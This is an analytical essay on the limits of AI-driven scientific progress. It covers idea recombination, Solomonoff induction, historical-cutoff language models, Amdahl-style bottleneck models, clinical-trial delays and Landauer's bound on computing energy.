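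After the transformer appeared in 2017, researchers' attention narrowed sharply. Inequality in keyword use, measured from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely concentrated), had been flat for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. More than half of the researchers' recorded moves between subfields ended in AI. Each breakthrough first raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but that number then fell. The decline was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and severe after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough can use up the variety of ideas that people would have combined to make the next one. They find the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold.

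Nouns are a crude stand-in for ideas, however. A field that settles on a common vocabulary may use fewer distinct nouns without having fewer ideas, and one word such as "transformer" can cover thousands of different inventions. Lu and colleagues say that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about language models. The decline also reflects where people chose to work, so it doesn't show that the unexplored ideas had run out. Someone directing a million machine researchers could order some of them to pursue unfashionable ideas, which is hard to do with people who need jobs and citations.

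But machines might also converge on the same ideas more than people do, especially if they are copies of one model. Jones's theorem assumes that the draws are independent. If a billion attempts produce only the same thousand ideas, they count as a thousand draws, and the best result in the exponential row is 7.5 instead of 21.3. Jones expects his results to hold if recipes resemble only their close neighbours, but he does not settle the general case.

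Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) give a small picture of what this might look like in *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*. They trained language models to answer open-ended questions about materials by building a graph of concepts and the relations between them. The models explored ideas two to three times more diverse than those of ordinary models. The researchers then let the graph keep growing to see what more computation would add.

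*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that built a graph of concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the graph any farther from its starting point, although the system kept adding them and finding connections between distant concepts. *Agentic Deep Graph Reasoning Yields Self-Organizing Knowledge Networks* (Buehler, 2025) reported an earlier experiment that looked more open-ended, with new concepts and links appearing over hundreds of rounds without levelling off. The two findings are compatible, because a graph can keep gaining concepts and links after it has stopped getting farther from its starting point.

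This does not establish a general limit on machine invention. The boundary may be specific to the model or the question it started from, and the graph received no new measurements that could have expanded it. Much may also remain to be invented within the boundary, since recombination was enough to produce the smartphone. Still, a system that only rearranges what it already has may need something other than more rounds. DeBardeleben suggests that eventually a fresh starting point or a real-world test is more useful than another iteration.

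## How much can be inferred from evidence already in hand

Real-world tests take time and money, so it matters how much a better mind could learn from existing results. *That Alien Message*, a short story Yudkowsky published in 2008, makes the boldest claim about this. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have a picture of about four million bits, and another arrives every ten years. By the third picture, they understand much of the physics of the five-dimensional world it shows. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humanity spends half a billion years learning to manipulate them, while only three days pass for the senders.

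The humans in the story stand for a fast AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but it would be "under direct consideration".

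The events of the story support a weaker claim. After ten years of thinking about the first picture, people are left with two rival theories. They can drop one only when the second picture arrives, and they have to make a major revision to the other after the third.

### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal, the computational physicist who wrote about band gaps, disputed the apple passage in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Three frames give the apple's height at three moments, which is just enough to calculate one acceleration. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 11 millimetres farther in the second interval than in the first. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the webcam measures this to within roughly 10%.

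Many theories fit that one number. Perhaps everything falls at a fixed rate, or the ground pulls on objects, or the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's law is a much stronger claim, that all masses attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Over a one-metre drop, the Earth's pull changes by only three parts in ten million. Einstein's corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion.

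A second apple would make Newton's law of gravitation harder to infer, because the two would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. With no other forces, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of that distance, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed a very sensitive balance, balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

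titotal then admits to a trick. The apple and the grass that illustrate the post are computer graphics, and the software that drew them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

One reader replied that general relativity predicts nearly the same force as Newton's law, so evidence that fits one fits the other. A mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry might also find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. titotal conceded that this was defensible for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including electromagnetism and special relativity. But a machine with three frames has no reason to make gravity agree with theories it does not know. The claim about three frames seems very hard to defend, and the reader chose not to try. Still, titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little evidence. A machine that had read all of physics would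 start with the results of several centuries of experiments.

### What processing cannot add

Information theory has an exact version of titotal's point. Let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* the data, and *Z* a conclusion that someone computes from the data. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The data processing inequality states that

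*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

*Y* and *Z* together reveal no more about *X* than *Y* alone, because *Z* was computed from *Y*, and *Z* alone can't reveal more than *Y* and *Z* together. So the conclusion, *Z*, never contains more information about the world, *X*, than the data, *Y*, did. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if a 3 and an 8 would have left exactly the same blur, no software can determine which it was. Background knowledge counts as part of *Y*, so someone who knows which cars were nearby may still identify the plate.

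The inequality limits what can be inferred from the evidence, but it doesn't show how close people are to that limit. For example, if a letter of a few hundred words is encrypted with a 128-bit key, almost certainly only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys would turn it into sensible English. Anyone who has the encrypted letter and knows the cipher therefore has enough information to determine the text, but nobody has enough computing power to find the key. When computation is the obstacle, more computing power can reveal a great deal without new data.

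Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what can be inferred, since one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Picking out one of 2ᵏ equally likely theories therefore takes at least *k* bits. A reader of titotal's post cites Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down, while a webcam frame contains millions. titotal answers that most of those bits are irrelevant or repetitive. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on shows nothing, and the 2,001st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

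### The ideal learner

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would use data. The learner considers every computer program that might be producing the data and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards any program that conflicts with what it has seen and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

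Suppose the program that produces the data is *L* bits long. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Each time the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have failed, and the learner discards them. After *m* mistakes, the total weight is at most 2⁻ᵐ. But the true program never fails, so its weight of 2⁻ᴸ always remains in the total. The learner so makes at most *L* mistakes, however long the data continue. If the data are partly random, a similar bound applies to the total squared error in the learner's probabilities.

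With a 500-bit program, that would mean at most 500 mistakes in total. But a program that produces webcam images has to describe the camera, the light, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. One of titotal's readers allowed a megabyte for this, or about eight million bits. The bound then permits eight million mistakes, so it guarantees nothing about the first three frames.

The bound also limits wrong predictions, but a learner can predict well with the wrong theory. If two programs have predicted every frame equally well, the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. Suppose a program with Einstein's gravity is 100 bits longer than one in which everything falls at a constant rate. Its weight starts 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, and that ratio stays the same as long as both programs predict the frames of apples equally well. So the ideal learner does consider general relativity, as Yudkowsky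 says, but only because it considers every computable theory from the start, and the frames don't single out general relativity, as titotal says.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, because some programs run forever without producing another bit and no general procedure can identify them all. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has the same problem because it uses Solomonoff's predictions to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, treat it as an upper limit on machine intelligence. No other agent can expect a higher average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more, though another may do better in a particular environment. Cruder versions can run on real computers, but they improve very slowly with more compute. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so a millionfold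 increase in compute adds only about 20 bits to the length of the programs they can try. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict text is a far more practical approximation to the same ideal, though nobody knows how close it can get.

### When chance sets the limit

Suppose a forecaster has to predict a long series of yes-or-no events. The available data point to the right answer 75% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the misleading cases from the others. The best strategy is to follow the data every time, which leaves an irreducible error of 25%. A forecaster who now gets 70% right can gain five percentage points by thinking better, but no amount of compute can add more than that. New data can raise the limit. With three independent sources, each right 75% of the time, following the majority gives the right answer 84% of the time.

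Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to this limit in forecasting elections and in many other real tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. Elections are a good example for their argument. If the polls put a candidate one point ahead, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of four points, the candidate wins about 60% of the time. Studying the same polls harder would not make the forecast any more certain.

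Tests of AI forecasting haven't refuted the prediction, but models now come much closer to the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. Models had already overtaken the general public. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

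Catching up would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and only a clear lead would count against it. The scores don't show where the limit on accuracy lies. A perfect forecaster would also score about 0.081 if the available data pointed to the right answer in 91% of cases. So the superforecasters' remaining error might be almost entirely due to chance, or they might be missing a lot of what the data could tell them.

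Forecasting elections is also a poor model for most invention. An election happens once, and its result depends on millions of decisions that polls measure badly. By contrast, whether a compound superconducts at a given temperature barely changes between tests, so a laboratory can repeat the measurement until the noise averages out. People fail to predict such properties mainly because they lack the right data or can't do the calculation, and more compute can help with the calculation.

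### Discoveries in old data

People have not drawn every useful inference from the evidence they have. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits a 1986 paper by Don Swanson, an information scientist, with the idea of making discoveries by combining published results. Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested from his reading that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but doctors still had to test the idea on patients. In a small trial in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition.

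Scientists can sometimes make discoveries by searching data they already have. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues found an extremely bright radio pulse, lasting a few thousandths of a second, in data an Australian telescope had recorded in 2001. It was the first fast radio burst identified, a kind of event astronomers had not known existed. A machine with enough compute could search every scientific archive for such anomalies, which no group of people has time to do.

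How much such a mind would find is unknown, and success probably depends on the kind of problem. The historian Benjamin Breen tried two models, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, on unsolved problems in the history of alchemy and in seventeenth-century letters. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he expects historians working with such models to make many advances, which he thinks was not true a year earlier. But he finds that the models do best when experts have already identified the problem, the records are digitised and the answer can be clearly proved or disproved. Swanson's and Lorimer's discoveries didn't start from a problem that anyone had posed.

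### The abstraction barrier

Combining known facts may be easier than forming a new concept. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current AI learns mostly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause, so it may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data.

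They illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with no scientific knowledge later than that of Newton's predecessors. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person in 1650 could have reached general relativity by thinking alone either. It took more than two centuries, during which people invented the missing mathematics and made observations that Newton's theory could not explain. A fairer comparison would let the machine write down its own ideas, learn from them and request new measurements. Lerchner also argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world. That philosophical claim is disputed, and the thought experiment doesn't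 establish it.

Einstein's work is a better test of what thought can do with existing evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Later measurements put the difference at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Einstein explained it in 1915 with general relativity, after eight years of work that began with imagining a person in free fall. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had far too little data to find the theory by generalising from examples, and that he needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation for puzzling facts. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

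### Models that have read only old books

As a direct test, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. Several groups have now built models of this kind.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 for the project Machina Mirabilis. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and a version of Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarises a *Nature* report, one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. The model mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old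 physics books. Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that include Planck's early work but not special relativity.

These failures are weak evidence, because the models are poor at science in general. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) compared their model, TypewriterLM, with Hla's and others. One test used difficult school science questions, on which guessing gets about 25%.

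| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, so they are not a fair test of the older models. But a model that does no better than chance on school science is unlikely to discover relativity.

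The largest of the historical models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also pose Hassabis's question but don't report an attempt to answer it. They did test whether talkie could write programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after talkie's training text ends. It sometimes succeeded when shown a few examples. In one case it saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples, though larger models did slightly better.

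Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text. talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books may have modern introductions or wrong dates in the catalogue. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and trained their model to follow instructions using answers made almost entirely of words from the old documents. They then measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed little change. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but a single leaked page about relativity could still spoil Hassabis's test.

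Another approach is to take a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test with five scientific disputes, three real and two made up. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein had reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when the names were disguised, where guessing would get 50%. Relativity was the only dispute on which it still did well in disguise, because it could recognise the formula. Memory is probably part of the explanation, but naming also helped with the made-up disputes, where there was no history to remember, so the names may have made the problem easier to understand. With only five disputes and one fairly small model, the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

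More compute would help these experiments only up to a point, because the supply of old text is limited. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than the largest training runs of 2020 and tens of thousands of times less than today's. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. A historical model's discovery of relativity would therefore be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, but failure might only mean that the model had too little training text.

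Researchers can avoid this shortage by using artificial worlds, where they know the hidden laws and can generate as much data as they like. In one experiment that 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system. Solomonoff's ideal learner would have favoured one short law that covered them all. Mullainathan is less pessimistic about mathematics. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and he considers this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the literature.

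*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI with both artificial worlds and historical cutoffs. It also considers the possibility that AI passes these tests but still makes no comparable discovery about the real world. The obstacle might then lie partly in physics, because the remaining theories may be too complicated, or may differ from current ones only in ways that no available experiment can detect.

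## Experiments, materials and time as the limiting inputs

When existing measurements don't show which of two theories is right, new measurements are needed, and thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell division or the setting of concrete. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to work out how much such limits would slow a very capable AI. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants.

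An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks that extra intelligence can be wasted in the same way when something else is scarce, and he lists five factors that could limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them
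- intrinsic complexity, as in human metabolism and in chaotic systems
- constraints from people, such as the rules for clinical trials and the reluctance to change habits
- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit

He regards only the physical laws as absolute limits. Given time, an AI might get around the others, for instance by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

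### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei guesses that such an AI would speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they depend mainly on talent, because the same few researchers often make several, sometimes on small budgets. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

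Better thinking would probably have shortened the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use as a programmable tool for cutting DNA, but part of the delay came from missing data. In the 1980s biologists knew only that bacterial DNA contained an odd repeated sequence. They needed many more sequenced genomes to notice, in 2005, that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Experiments showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2012 that researchers could make it cut a DNA sequence of their choice.

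Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of a century happening in one. The average speed is similar in both cases, so the difference lies in how much time there is to wait for results. If an experiment takes six months and a project needs eight of them, each planned from the results of the one before, the project takes at least four years. A million laboratories could run a million such projects at once without any of them finishing sooner.

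Amodei's public statements have since become bolder. In September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In November he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, as calling this impossible. The timing has hardly changed, because the five to ten years in Amodei's essay started from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. But he was more cautious about the outcome in the essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that the damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

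### Three models of a millionfold increase

Amodei gives no formula for how the limiting factors work. Three simple models show how much the result depends on which formula is chosen. In each, the amount of thinking grows a millionfold while the supply of experiments stays the same.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a job that can use them. If a share *s* of the work can't go any faster, and everything else goes *N* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

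1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If a research project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments, thinking a million times faster speeds up the project just under 10 times, and thinking even faster can't speed it up more than 10 times.

Output might instead grow as a power of the amount of thinking, with diminishing returns but no upper limit. A millionfold increase in thinking would then multiply output by about 63 (10^1.8) if the exponent is 0.3, and by about 4 if it is 0.1.

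Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a formula that does have one. They divide production into a physical input *P*, such as arms, trucks and classrooms, and an intelligence input *I*, which makes good use of the physical one:

*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, and τ is the weight of the physical input. The value of ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, which makes ρ equal to −2/3. When ρ is negative, the term with *I* shrinks towards zero as intelligence grows, and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × *P*. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, output starts at 1 and cannot rise above about 2.8 unless the physical input also grows.

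| Increase in thinking | Amdahl's law, a tenth of the work fixed | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Power law, exponent 0.1 | Saturation, elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 10.0 | 63 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Ceiling | 10 | none | none | 2.8 |

A model without a ceiling can give a smaller gain than one with a ceiling. With an exponent of 0.1, matching the tenfold gain in the Amdahl column would take ten billion times as much thinking.

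All three models are versions of Kording and Marinescu's formula. An elasticity of 0.5 gives Amdahl's law exactly, and an elasticity of 1 gives a power law. With equal weights, a millionfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 88 at 0.9, by 1,000 at 1 and by about 250,000 at 2. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a modest improvement may disagree mainly about the elasticity. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation doesn't include it, because it treats research effort as a single quantity.

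### Evidence for a bottleneck

Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and experiments. Kording and Marinescu take their value of 0.6 from studies of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, reasoning that labour is more like intelligence and machinery more like a physical input. They also collect indirect evidence that extra intelligence has diminishing returns. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even in its best decades. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

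These findings suggest diminishing returns but don't show a ceiling, since a power law would also fit them. They also concern fairly small increases in intelligence. Early chatbots could not have run a research project.

Drug development is better evidence. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, yet the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years, according to OpenAI. An important measurement became 190,000 times cheaper without making drug development cheaper, as Amdahl's law predicts if sequencing was never a large part of the cost. Stricter regulation and the early discovery of the easiest drugs may also have contributed to the rising cost.

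Progress can be much faster where a computer can do both the searching and the checking, because nothing has to wait for a laboratory and Amdahl's law therefore sets hardly any limit. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a public table of large networks. Each of its 126 entries is the largest known network in which no point has more than a certain number of links and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart. Between January and early October 2026, people broke records 192 times, across 80 of the entries. The log of earlier records is incomplete, and it doesn't prove that AI caused the surge.

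### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben uses the term "scarcity inversion" for how the limits on science would change if reasoning became abundant. Expert time is scarce now. The scarce things would then be good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. DeBardeleben admits that capable machines should make choosing and checking easier too, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

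He describes an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. A million times more thinking could raise the number of proposals to ten billion, but the laboratory could still test only two.

How much the extra proposals help depends on the simulation's accuracy. Suppose simulated scores and true quality both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of *r* between them, and measure each in standard deviations above its mean. On average, the best-scoring candidate's true quality is then *r* times its score. As in the lottery of ideas, the top score is about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and 6.1 for a billion. If *r* is 0.5, going from a thousand candidates to a billion raises the winner's expected quality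 from 1.6 to about 3.0. Raising *r* to 0.95 has about the same effect with only a thousand candidates. A better simulation can therefore help as much as a millionfold increase in proposals, but improving it usually takes more measurements.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, looks for the limit in the thinking of the people who direct AI systems. A task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning the AI can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes. Better AI reduces this effort, but the effort still doubles when the task doubles in size.

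Liang applies the same idea to scientific research. If 90% of the labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speed-up. That agrees with Amodei's century of biology in about a decade, but Liang assumed the 10% figure. At 1% the limit would be a hundredfold, and at 30% only about threefold.

Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of insights in a few days. An AI that learned during a task could also need much less direction, since each decision would make later ones easier to predict. Neither faster thinking nor learning during the task shortens the physical delays, which Liang leaves out of the model and treats as an additional constraint.

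### Trials, colliders and mirrors

Clinical trials are subject to several of Amodei's limits. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because only a huge trial can distinguish a small benefit from chance. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he guessed that trials of better drugs would take about a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, says she thinks he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed.

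Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Tests on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and about 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But the trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait until enough participants break a bone. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

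A rough calculation suggests that both are partly right. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 330 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that reduces fractures by 30%. If 1% of untreated people break a bone each year, a trial with 12,000 participants reaches that number in a little over three years. If the drug reduced fractures by 70%, the trial would need only about 29 fractures and would reach that number in less than five months. So a much more effective drug can have a much shorter trial, but greater confidence in an ordinary drug doesn't shorten its trial. Even with the better drug, bones take time to respond, and a five-month trial would not reveal side effects that take years to develop.

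Trials can sometimes measure an earlier sign of benefit, such as bone density. Getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process. Amodei hopes that AI will also produce better simulations of the human body, so that fewer drugs fail. Teslo replies that AI would have to learn from human data, which come from trials. Treatments for ageing are the hardest to test, and Amodei concedes that if people found a way to double the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know by then that they had.

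In particle physics, the delay comes mostly from building the instrument. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the collider produced its first proton collisions in 2009. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with today's data, though they might get a bigger collider built sooner. Running the machine also takes time, because random error falls with the square root of the number of collisions. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many collisions.

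Builders also depend on tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skills that people can use but can't fully put into words. Many of the tricks behind Zeiss's mirrors are tacit, so a machine that had read every document about the mirrors might still be unable to make one. Sometimes even the makers don't know what their process depends on. In the 2000s American engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, but some of what they made was faulty. They eventually found that the modern process removed an essential impurity, which the original makers had not known they relied on. A machine with good sensors might have found the impurity sooner, but it would still have had to make and test some batches.

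### Better experiments and more of them

A better mind could learn more by choosing its experiments well, just as a player can find a number from 1 to 1,000 with only ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. How much science could gain this way depends on how wasteful its current choices of experiments are.

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out, give some idea of how much software and automation can reduce the number of experiments and the time they take. In 2025 Keith Brown's group at Boston University reviewed published tests of these laboratories. The typical one needed about a sixth as many experiments as a comparison method to reach the same result, but that method was often random choice, which a good chemist would easily beat. In the same year, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University collected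 at least ten times more data in a given time than earlier versions had, by continuously changing the conditions and measuring the reaction instead of waiting for each experiment to finish.

Both results come mainly from work with small samples and standard procedures. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help less where science depends on unique observations, expeditions or very large facilities. Even in favourable cases, these gains are tiny compared with a millionfold increase in thinking.

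Running experiments in parallel can sometimes save time. The player can ask all ten questions at once, for example, by writing the numbers in binary and asking about each digit. If each question were a month-long experiment, the answer would arrive after one month instead of ten. But this works only if researchers can list the possible answers in advance. When a result suggests an explanation nobody had considered, they can't plan the experiment to test it until they have that result.

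Real projects often combine parallel and sequential experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. A robotic laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The robots handled thousands of mixtures in each round, but the model had to wait for each round's results before planning the next.

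People and machines can also build more laboratories. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to the physical input, so twice as many laboratories would eventually allow twice the output. This expansion would be slow at recent rates. The American economy's stock of physical and other capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, which doubles it in about 21 years. The price of industrial robots fell only to about a fifth of its 1995 level by 2025.

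AI could raise those rates by inventing better instruments, like those that made DNA sequencing cheaper, or by designing robots that build more robots. How fast such robots could multiply depends on engineering, but today's factories are far from any physical limit, since some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes.

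## What the known laws of physics leave room for

Bacteria prove that physics permits machines that copy themselves quickly. For many other technologies, physicists can calculate the physical limit on performance without an example from nature. The gap between that limit and today's best devices is the most any inventor, however intelligent, could gain.

### How far today's devices are from their limits

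In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit. Before the erasure the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. A system with *W* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the erasure lowers the bit's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature *T* they gain it by absorbing at least this much heat:

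*E* = *kT* ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J

NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data center built with its Vera Rubin chips performs 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 25 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But one operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a highly efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per four-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, today's hardware uses about 8,000 to 800,000 times the minimum.

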